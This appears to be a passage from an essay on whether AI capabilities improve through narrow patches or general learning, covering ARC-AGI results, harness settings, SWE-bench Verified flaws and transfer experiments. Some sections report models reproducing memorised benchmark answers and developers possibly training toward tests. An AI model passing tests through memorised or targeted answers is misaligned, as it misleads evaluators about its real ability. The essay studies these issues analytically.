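H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

A better agent reduces the human effort needed per decision, but a job twice as long still takes twice the effort. In Liang's simulations of 5,000 decisions, a more capable agent cut the effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, where one unit is the work of specifying one decision.

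Liang acknowledges that the assumptions largely build in this proportionality, and says the most likely way for the model to fail is that agents start to learn during a job. If the share of decisions that need specifying were 1/t at the tth decision, the person would have to specify only about 9 of the 5,000, compared with 1,500 if the share stayed at 30%.

The patchwork view concerns the human effort needed to move an AI to another kind of job, so effort that grows with the amount of work within one job is not evidence for it. A manager who checks one record in twenty spends twice as long on 1,000 records as on 500, whether a person or an AI filled them in. If testers had a clerk process 100 records and an AI process 1,000, the extra checking would make the AI look harder to train than it was.

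#### Whether people are a fair yardstick

Goldfeder and colleagues object to treating human abilities as the model of generality. They argue that evolution shaped people for a limited set of tasks, and that people cannot see how many other tasks they do badly. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered the best chess player ever but is much weaker than a modern chess program. The blogger shash42 similarly suggests that people generalise very well to changes in their physical surroundings, because that ability evolved over so long a time, but less well in abstract mathematics.

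This is a good reason not to call a system fully general just because r has reached 1. It is a weaker objection to the test, which concerns work that people want done and that some people can learn. However specialised people are, an r of 1 means that preparing the system takes no more human work than preparing a person. The baseline will be hard to meet for laundry and easy to meet for number theory, so an average over both would hide large differences. For activities that nobody can learn, b(k) is undefined and the test doesn't apply.

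### Conditions for a fair test

Outsiders should choose the activities, and only after the developer has finished training the model, so that the developer can't train for the test. Keeping the exact questions secret is no longer enough. shash42 points out that a developer who knows only a description of the tasks can produce data aimed at them. The outsiders could draw activities at random from a long list of paid work, so that nobody picks them for being hard.

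The list should describe work as it was before people gave parts of it to AI. Cotra discusses a proposal by the software entrepreneur Steve Newman to track the share of live problem reports on GitHub that AI resolves. Once AI can handle one kind of report, people use it for all reports of that kind, so the reports left for people are the ones AI can't resolve. A test drawn from those remaining reports would show AI failing year after year, however much it improved.

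Developers must disclose earlier preparation. If a laboratory spent 2,000 hours on a simulated records office last year, its model might need only 2 more hours this year, and r would look tiny. Narayanan gives a small example. He used to play rock-paper-scissors with each new chatbot, letting it go first and winning every time, and the model failed to see why. Between versions of GPT-4, the behaviour changed sharply. He assumed that OpenAI had trained the model to understand its situation better, but from outside he could only guess. General training need not count towards h(k), just as a clerk's schooling doesn't count as training for the records office. But developers should report any practice material built for that activity, or a closely related one, next to h(k) in the results.

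The measure of human effort has to include all work on the harness and all checking and correction, including corrections by customers. In May 2026 Google said that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, but developing that prompt may have taken weeks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) questioned how much the result showed, because Google had not made clear how many attempts came before the successful one, whether engineers had fitted the harness to the task, or what it counted as human intervention.

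AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, in ARC Prize's standard harness, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Such an adapter is a patch if engineers have to write another for each activity, but if they write it once and it then works for everything, it adds nothing to h(k) for later activities.

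The AI system and the newcomer must be held to the same standard of reliability. Otherwise, the system may seem to need little preparation only because people accept worse work from it. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper co-authored by Kapoor and Narayanan that proposes that developers measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy. Liang shows why small differences in reliability add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, completes 100 steps without an error only 36.6% of the time. To keep the chance of an error-free run between checks at 80% or higher, a person must check that agent every 22 steps, but an agent that is right 99.9% of the time only every 223.

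Liang also cites Andrej Karpathy's observation that each extra nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same engineering effort. If each nine took 20 hours, reaching 90% would take 20 hours and reaching 99.9% would take 60, so the choice of standard could change r threefold. High standards also take many trials to verify. To be 95% confident that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time, testers need about 300 consecutive successes. It makes sense to set the standard according to how serious errors would be. Narayanan thinks this difference explains much of where agents do and don't work well. For example, it is easier to delete a bad paragraph from a research summary than to recover money an agent spent on the wrong thing.

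Testers should record how far each activity lies from the tasks the model trained on. Otherwise, easy successes close to the training tasks could be mistaken for general ability. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that modify themselves, has levels based on this distance. At the lowest level, an agent replays a game it has already played. Higher levels use fresh versions of a game, harder versions and different games. The benchmark also sorts games by whether they mainly demand exploration, reasoning or planning. Office work has no equally clear measure, but testers could ask people who don't know the results to compare each activity with the developer's list of training tasks. They would probably place expense reports in an unfamiliar program close to the training tasks, the records office further away, and a first negotiation with an angry supplier further still.

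Finally, the result has to repeat over several rounds, with new activities and newer models, because a single result could be luck. Engineers also gain experience and better tools, so h(k) could fall even if models learned no faster than before. To separate these causes, the same engineers could prepare both last year's model and the new one in each round. Suppose last year's model originally took 40 hours to prepare. If both models now take 10 hours, the engineers or their tools have improved. If the new model takes 10 hours but the old one still takes 40, the improvement is in the new model.

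Such a test would be affordable. If each of 20 activities had five newcomers working 30 hours apiece, the baseline would take 3,000 hours, or $150,000 at $50 an hour. That is half the $300,000 that one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. Getting developers to disclose their training material would be harder than paying the newcomers.

### What each result would do to the competing views

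In the table, a system passes if its r is about 1 or lower over several rounds that meet these conditions.

| Result | Training version | Network version | One general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single model passes on distant activities | Much weaker | Weaker, unless a network passed first | Much stronger |
| r stays well above 1, and newer models do no better | Stronger | Little change | Weaker |
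| r falls with each round but stays above 1 | Little change, since patches may help one another | Little change | Slightly stronger |
| A model passes only on activities close to its training tasks | Slightly stronger | Little change | Slightly weaker |
| A network passes on distant activities, and no member can | Little change | Much stronger | Slightly weaker |
| A network passes, but one member does as well alone | Much weaker | No support | Much stronger |
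| Human effort is low, but the system retrains heavily for each activity | Patching has become cheap; generality stays open | Little change | Open |
| A system fails at one hard activity | Little change | Little change | Little change |

To credit a network with an ability, testers have to compare it fairly with its members, as described earlier, and record which system did what. AGI Society makes this point about OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. An internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra produced the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. OpenAI's systems can do both together, but this doesn't show that Astra can do both alone. If engineers build a new specialist by hand for each activity, their hours count towards h(k), and the network will probably fail the test.

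Results that depend on heavy retraining are the hardest to interpret. A system might read the records office's handbook, write 50,000 practice cases overnight, train on them and be ready by morning, after one hour of human help. With a baseline of 30 hours, r is 0.03. For the county, this is as good as a general learner. By Chollet's definition the system is still inefficient, because it needed far more experience than a clerk. It might also fail at work for which it could not invent realistic practice. Testers could run the trial twice, once with unlimited practice and once with only as many cases as the clerk sees. A system that passes both times learns efficiently, while one that passes only with unlimited practice has automated its own patching.

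A high r over several years would be good evidence for the training version, but it would not reliably predict the next year's r. Cotra suspected that models lacked one or two key abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning without huge amounts of data. If those abilities reached human level, the unevenness might disappear all at once. Narayanan thought a long delay was more likely but agreed that it was not logically necessary. If Cotra is right, r could stay near 4 for many rounds and then drop below 1 with a single new model.

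One failure is very weak evidence against generality. If activities are independent, a system that can learn 90% of new ones with as little help as a person needs will still fail at least one of ten about 65% of the time. Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage allowed for this when they proposed ten very different tasks as a test of AI. They would accept success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. Under the same assumption of independence, the 90% system would succeed at eight or more about 93% of the time, while a system that can learn half of new activities would do so only about 5% of the time.

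## Whether gaps have reopened as tests were replaced

Until someone runs that trial over several rounds, benchmarks are the longest record of gaps closing and opening. Once AI models master a benchmark, people replace it with another, and the same models often do badly on the new one. A low score may mean that a gap has reopened, but it can also result from how the test's designers chose the tasks, graded the answers or connected the model to the test.

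### Three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that François Chollet started in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns. In version 1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to let objects fall as if under gravity, or to erase everything but the largest shape. People take about 30 seconds per task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the latest version.

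AI made slow progress on these puzzles for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of them with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold by early 2024, but the best score was still only about 34%. At the end of that year, OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, scored 87.5%, according to Maginative's *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI*. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think later scored above 96%.

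Version 2 came out on 24 March 2025. It kept the grids but combined several rules in one task, or used symbols whose meaning the solver had to infer. A key in one corner might show which colour stands for which operation. People needed about five minutes per task. The first AI scores eWeek listed ranged from 0% for Claude 3.7 to 1.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% within a year. Entrants in ARC Prize's annual competition, whose systems must run offline on limited computing power, took longer. Their best score was 24% in 2025. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and four teams passed 85%, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

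Version 3, from March 2026, consists of 135 simple computer games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. People who completed a game took a median of about eight minutes. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, although it had scored 93% on version 1. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% in one of the two harnesses that ARC Prize uses (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

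| Version | Launch | First AI scores | Later high score | Time until an AI scored about 85% | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | 20% (2020) | Over 96% | About 5 years | Online workers averaged 64% |
| 2 | March 2025 | 0% to 1.3% | 91.25% | Under 1 year | At least two people solved each task |
| 3 | March 2026 | 0.1% to 0.5% | 100% | Under 9 months | At least two of ten people completed each game |

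ARC Prize often gives the human score on version 3 as 100%, but this means only that at least two of ten testers completed each game. If each tester had just a 30% chance of completing a game, at least two of the ten would succeed about 85% of the time. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. For the 64% on version 1, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study of 1,729 online workers. AI therefore caught up with ordinary people earlier than a comparison with 100% suggests.

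The designers went from 30-second puzzles to five-minute ones and then to eight-minute games to keep finding tasks that people could solve and AI could not. A general learner could show the same pattern, because it too would fail at harder tasks first. Opus 4.6's fall from 93% to 0.5% is harder to explain this way, because an eight-minute game is not so much harder than a 30-second puzzle that a good general learner should fail almost completely.

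### How much of the gap was in the harness

Part of the explanation is that the test limited what models could remember. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on version 3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

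OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the model's reasoning from move to move and the other, *compaction*, to summarise a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. The same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while its *provider adapter* preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The gap remains in newer models. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter, and that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard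 harness, at 81.2%.

ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. But human testers remembered their thoughts between moves, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people. The standard score depends partly on a separate useful skill, writing down what the model will need later.

The adapter is also not a patch for these games, because OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex. A harness that researchers at Duke University built around three of the public games is closer to a patch. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a fourth game but stayed at 0% on a fifth. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as proof that such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. The result looks more mixed, since the harness helped greatly with one of the two games it was not built around.

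The scoring formula also makes progress look sudden. If a good human tester needs h moves to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²

apart from a small bonus for beating the human. A model that needs five times as many moves gets 4%, and the test then stops it. One that needs twice as many gets 25%, and one that needs the same number gets 100%. A steady improvement in learning could therefore show up as a leap. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* points out that this makes scores on version 3 incomparable with those on the earlier versions, which counted only correct answers.

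The formula explains only part of the leap, though. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. Chollet's definition of intelligence concerns how much experience a learner needs, and on these games Astra needed less than people did. Astra was still much more expensive than human testers. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 private games, compared with about $13 per game for a human tester.

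### From passing tests to code that people would accept

Coding benchmarks show how a test can hide a gap. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects. A model gets a report and the project's code, and passes if its change to the code satisfies tests it cannot see. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

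OpenAI engineers audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 had not solved consistently and found faulty tests or descriptions in at least 59.4% of them (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). In one, the tests called a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. The faulty problems make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. A perfect programmer who had never seen the answers might therefore score only about 84%, three points more than the best model. Faulty problems would then account for most of the roughly 19 points that the best model missed.

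Some of the successes were not genuine either. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions, so it must have seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the engineers considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required an option whose name was not in the report, and the model recalled the name from the project's release notes. OpenAI stopped publishing its scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels it "Flawed".

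FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched on 27 October 2026, instead grades a change on whether the project's maintainers would accept it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The stricter standard, rather than a reopened gap, might account for the entire drop from 81% to 49%. Reed noted that maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Half of 80.9% is about 40%, so models that scored around 80% on the old test could have scored in the forties by this standard. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ. But models were already writing working code that maintainers would reject before anyone graded for it, so FrontierCode probably revealed an existing gap rather than a new one.

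### Elementary mistakes

The record of small, embarrassing failures is less orderly, because people seldom retest them under the same conditions. Some seem to have disappeared, such as chatbots' failure to see why they kept losing to Narayanan at rock-paper-scissors. Others are hard to judge. A model that now correctly answers that 9.9 is bigger than 9.11 may have learned to compare decimals, or its developers may have trained it on that question, which had been famous since 2024. To find out which, researchers would have to test the model on new variants of the question.

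Current models still make mistakes about pictures, or are at least unreliable with them, as the Google DeepMind exam with the coffee mugs showed in November 2026. Whether the leading models can now read analog clocks is less certain, because the Stanford index's figure of about half correct is for a single model. GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2 may do better.

These failures are consistent with the results on ARC-AGI-3. People see its games as coloured pictures, but the harness gives a model each frame as text. A model can therefore master all 135 games and still miscount mugs in a photograph. Progress on the games shows that models have become better at exploring and planning, but it does not narrow the gap in vision.

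### How choosing failures distorts the record

All these tests focus on things AI does badly, and this alone can make gaps seem to reopen. Suppose a model solves 900 of 1,000 candidate tasks. If a new benchmark includes only the other 100, the model scores 0% on it, even though it failed only 10% of the original tasks.

A year later, a new model solves 60 of the 100 tasks but fails 10 that the old model could do. Its benchmark score is 60%, while its success rate on all 1,000 tasks has risen only from 90% to 95%. The author collects the new model's 50 failures into a second benchmark, and the score falls back to 0%. A chart of the two benchmarks would show a gap closing and then reopening completely, even though the share of tasks that AI fails fell by half over the year.

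Luck makes the distortion worse. Suppose instead that all 1,000 tasks are equally hard, and the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right. The author again ends up with about 100 failures. If the model retries them, it will solve about 90, and a gap will appear to have closed although the model has not changed.

ARC Prize (2025) openly looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and says that AGI will have arrived when it can no longer find any. Unlike the invented author, though, it did not keep a game for version 3 just because a particular model had failed it. Its designers tried out 414 candidate games on people and kept only those that at least two testers could complete. They had selected for difficulty to AI earlier, when they settled on a kind of task that AI found hard. So the 0.5% score at launch was a real failure at these games, but it doesn't show how much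 else that people find easy was beyond AI at the time.

Luck cannot explain the failure either, because newer models failed too. In the spring of 2026, after the launch, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The gap had to close through a change in the models or their harnesses, so the time it took is worth examining.

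### Whether gaps close faster, and through what kind of training

On the ARC-AGI series, the time from launch to a score of about 85% fell from about five years to less than one, and then to less than nine months. This speedup is probably real. Designers could have produced it by aiming each new version only slightly beyond what current models could do, but versions 2 and 3 started from lower scores than version 1. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned after 18 months, fits the pattern, though its faults make it a poor measure of how quickly models master a test.

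Later gaps may have closed faster because more people worked on them. The 2020 competition on version 1 offered $20,000 in prizes and drew 913 teams, while the 2026 competitions drew 8,466. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC-AGI scores with their new models in 2025. A gap that took a few people five years to close may have taken thousands of people one year, so shorter times do not show that each gap took less human work. They are consistent with both the patchwork picture and its rival.

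Developers probably trained their models for the first two versions of ARC-AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model could generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. The ARC Prize team believes that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. When the team tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt gave the colours only as numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI, but the model's reasoning used the correct ARC-AGI colour names, such as green for 3.

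Such training can produce high scores without general ability. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (Cognizant, 2026) reports that a model with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data alone, solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks of version 1. Training and testing together took little more than four hours on one chip. The model solved only about 17% of the tasks on version 2, which is harder but uses the same kind of grids. Most of its skill did not carry over, which fits the patchwork picture, but a result from such a small model is weak evidence of how far a large model's skills carry over.

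The evidence for version 3 is mixed. Its designers made the private games different from the 25 public ones so that practice on the public set would help less. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said at the launch that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. Improvement has since been rapid. GPT-5.6 Sol also won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended, but the game is a sequel, so it was partly familiar. ARC Prize does not report whether OpenAI trained Astra on games like those in the test.

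Specialised systems improved quickly too. Tufa Labs won a preview competition in 2025 with 12.58% and the full competition in 2026 with 72.56%. The two competitions used different private games, but the rise shows that targeted work can close much of this gap. Astra's 99.9% would be much stronger evidence of general learning if OpenAI confirmed that it had built no similar games for training.

*ARC-AGI-3* gives an explanation close to the patchwork view. It argues that current models can master any field in which they have enough background knowledge and a program can check the answers exactly. On this account, "jagged" is the wrong word because a model's strengths follow its training. Astra's success at the games is consistent with this account, because games have exact win conditions. A similar leap in work that no program can score would count against it.

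The next version may not test that directly. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 and is aiming it at the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. Most people seldom have such ideas on demand. A low AI score will show a new capability gap if ARC Prize again requires that at least two of ten ordinary testers succeed. Without that rule, a low score might only show that AI cannot do something most people cannot do either.

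### What a measure of jaggedness would have to show

The index J of Morris and colleagues measures how widely a model's scores spread around its own average on a human scale. It could in principle track reopening gaps, but only if its list of tasks kept growing. Suppose a model scores one standard deviation above the human average on 50 tasks and one below on another 50, so that J is 1. Developers train it on the weak tasks until it scores +1 on all 100, and J falls to 0. Then people try 50 new activities, and the model scores −1 on each. J rises to 0.94 over all 150 tasks but is still 0 over the original 100.

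Testers would also have to draw the new tasks at random, as in the test of added effort, for instance from a pool of real jobs like the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. If they added only tasks that models were already known to fail, J would stay high however much the models improved.

J would still mix old tasks with new ones, and only the new ones bear on whether gaps keep reopening. A more direct measure is the share of newly drawn activities at which the best model falls short of a competent person before anyone has prepared it for them. Suppose testers draw 100 new activities each year. If the model falls short on 40, 41 and 39 of them in three successive years, while developers close all the earlier gaps, progress is coming from patches. If it falls short on 40, 20 and 10, something more general is improving. With 100 activities the margin of error is about 10 points either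 way, so a fall from 40 to 35 could easily be chance.

ARC Prize's criterion is that no task remains that is easy for people and hard for AI, but whether a model appears to meet it depends on how hard people look for such tasks. A model that answers 99.9% of elementary questions correctly still gets 1,000 wrong in every million, and a determined tester will find some of them. Recording how many hours testers need to find each new failure would be more informative. If the hours rise steeply from one generation of models to the next, gaps are becoming rare, even if models initially score 0% on the benchmark built from those failures.

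## Whether training on some tasks improves others

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company trained GPT-6 Astra on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, so its near-perfect score could reflect general learning or targeted training. Researchers who train a model themselves avoid this problem because they know which tasks they used and can test it on others. If the patchwork picture is right, the gains should shrink quickly as the test tasks become less like the training tasks, whereas if one general ability is growing, the gains should extend to much less similar tasks.

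### How a transfer experiment works

In a small hobby project, training a language model on some puzzles helped it solve others. *Let's teach an LLM to play a game* (Brand, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves disks between pegs one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one, until they are all stacked on a chosen peg. After practising with three and four disks, the model could also solve two-disk puzzles and some with five. In a longer training run with up to six disks, it solved about half of the harder five-disk positions but made no progress with six or seven.

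Brand also changed which peg the disks had to end up on. For one of the new pegs, the trained model did much worse than it had before training. A person who can solve the puzzle would hardly notice this change, so human intuition is a poor guide to which tasks are close to a model's training.

A full experiment needs a base model with known scores, a training set, and test tasks ranging from near ones, which share the training set's subject or tools, to far ones, which share neither. It also needs a control, because training can raise scores without improving the skill being tested. Suppose a model scores 40% on a programming test before maths training and 46% after it. A second copy, trained for just as long on unrelated exercises, scores 44% because it has learned to state its answers in the required form. The maths therefore accounts for only 2 of the 6 points gained.

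Researchers often test a model on tasks held out from the collection it was trained on, but this is a poor test of transfer. Surge AI, a company that sells training environments, explains that a model can learn the quirks of an environment's tools, graders and task templates. The held-out tasks have the same quirks, so a model that has learned nothing else will still do well on them.

Contamination is harder to rule out, because researchers who start from someone else's model can't inspect all of its pretraining data. If that data included a test, the model's score before the new training may be so high that it can't improve much, and the experiment will understate transfer. Or the new training may only teach the model to use answers it had already memorized, and the experiment will overstate transfer.

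### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that are good at maths and found that many had gained little in other areas from their training. To find out why, they trained two copies of Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters, only on maths problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. The other learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model.

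| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest maths) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

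Both copies learned contest maths, but the copy trained by imitation lost much of its ability to program, follow instructions and hold a conversation. The copy trained by reinforcement learning did no worse on any of these tests, and gained 11 points in programming and 15 in science.

Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a *transferability index*. For each test, they divide the gain by the score before training, then average these relative gains within each group of tests. The index is

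TI = 100% × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on maths tests)

For reinforcement learning, the index is about 80% for other kinds of reasoning and 29% for tasks that need little reasoning. Each figure depends mostly on one test with a very low starting score. Without the planning test, the 80% falls to about 15%, and without the conversation test, the 29% falls to about 5%. The copy trained by imitation improved almost as much at planning, even though it got worse at much else. Both copies may have learned only how to lay out answers to such questions, which a control group could have revealed.

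The results also depend on the base model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave the same 48,000 maths problems to Qwen3-14B and to Google's Gemma-3-12B. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. When the researchers added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, its programming improved, but not all of its other skills did.

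Their explanation is that reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model chooses. In a simplified version of their mathematical model, training keeps the strategies that worked on the most similar practice problems and eliminates the rest. If the model always carries out its chosen strategy correctly, its chance of success on a new task becomes

p(after) = p(strategy kept and suitable) / p(strategy kept)

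where both probabilities on the right are those from before training. Suppose a model tries strategy A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, and maths training keeps A and B. On a new task that only B can solve, its success rate rises from 30% to 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5%. On a task that only C can solve, it falls from 20% to zero. The same practice can therefore help with one subject and harm another, and two models with different habits can move in opposite directions.

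Cheng and colleagues checked this against 3,840 solutions from the trained Qwen. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory predicts. But 12.7% of the solutions used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the untrained model's 16 attempts at the same question. The untrained model may have used these strategies too rarely for them to appear, so this doesn't prove that the strategies were new. A strategy that a model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

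They also counted how many problems a model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Most often, training raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered this count. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, Qwen's success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

If this explanation is right, some transfer comes from making better use of skills the model learned in pretraining. That could close many gaps without a separate patch for each, which favours the general view. But it would not help with work that requires a strategy the model has never learned, and developers would still have to teach that strategy.

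### From office work to programming

Agents are trained on tasks that are closer to most paid work. The widest transfer between subjects comes from *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, by Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues at Surge AI (2026). They trained a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters on just 363 tasks in 27 categories, such as spreadsheets, scheduling and web browsing, none of which involved software engineering. They then tested it on tasks they had held back from training and on five outside benchmarks.

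| Test | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI's own unused tasks | 10.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon (work with many tools) | 22.2 | 31.8 | 9.6 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8 | 60.1 | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7 | 59.2 | 3.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 20.5 | 26.3 | 5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9 | 47.7 | 2.8 |

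The gains shrink by about half on Toolathlon and by two-thirds or more on the other outside tests, but they do not disappear. Toolathlon is the outside test most similar to Surge AI's tasks, because Surge AI modelled those tasks on it and reused some of its tools.

The agent's habits also changed after training. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test of its code rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112. In an office task about an online shop, the untrained model calculated a conversion rate above 100% because it had divided two columns the wrong way round. The trained model first worked out the order of customers' actions. Checking work and understanding the data are useful in almost any job, so these habits could plausibly transfer.

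The gain in programming might come from imitating another model, though, rather than from practice at office work. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it may have picked up Kimi's working habits. Mehta and colleagues did not design the experiment to separate the two explanations. They also did only one full training run, and a company that sells environments benefits from showing that a few hundred of its tasks improve a model's general ability.

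In October 2026 Surge AI published a second experiment, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026). It used only reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 programming tasks. The model's scores rose on all six coding benchmarks tested, including two that used harnesses it had not trained in. On SWE-Marathon, where an agent may work for up to ten hours, it completed five of 20 projects, up from one.

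This is transfer from programming to other programming, but it shows that the model had mainly lacked thoroughness. In its typical failed attempt on one benchmark before this training, the model passed 86% of the tests for the feature it had to add. It could do most of the work but missed a requirement or checked too little. The reward gave partial credit for each requirement, but none if the agent broke something that had worked before. Unlike knowledge of a particular program, a habit of completing and checking the work would carry over to many tasks.

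Both experiments measured programming skill on SWE-Bench Pro. Training on 1,700 programming tasks raised Kimi's score by 4.7 points from 60.1%, while training on 363 office tasks raised Qwen's by 5.8 points from 20.5%. Kimi had less room to improve, and its training removed about 12% of its failures, compared with about 7% for Qwen. The models and methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but training on office tasks seems to have provided a good part of the benefit of training on programming itself.

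*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports results similar in kind to Surge AI's, from agents trained in one environment and tested in others. Training agents to answer questions with a search engine raised their scores in WebShop, a simulated online shop, by 7.67 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 18.48 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. Training in one environment usually raised scores in others but sometimes lowered them, and the agents still did much better in the environment where they had trained.

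*CrossEnv* (2026) tests whether models can combine skills without practising every combination. After training, models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all did better at tasks that combined familiar environments in new ways. The two larger models also improved at tasks that took 24 to 28 tool calls, although no training task had needed more than 14. These results are encouraging for the idea of teaching 60 ingredients instead of 8,000 combinations, but every ingredient was already familiar. They don't show whether a model could handle a new one, such as the county records office's unknown program from the 1990s.

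### Removing hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Most experiments add training on some tasks and look for gains on others. Moonshot instead removed training data when it tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, less useful to hackers. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company cut data about cyberattacks from the training text and the RL environments but kept general programming. In Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the filtered model scored 81.0% and a similar unfiltered version scored 90.5%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

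Filtering out the specialised material doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, so that material did help. But the filtered model still beat K3 by 48 points, which is 83% of the unfiltered model's 57.5-point lead. If the filter caught everything, this is strong evidence of transfer, because the model became good at hacking with hardly any practice at it. Presumably this is because hacking requires reading code, planning and persistence, which the model practised elsewhere.

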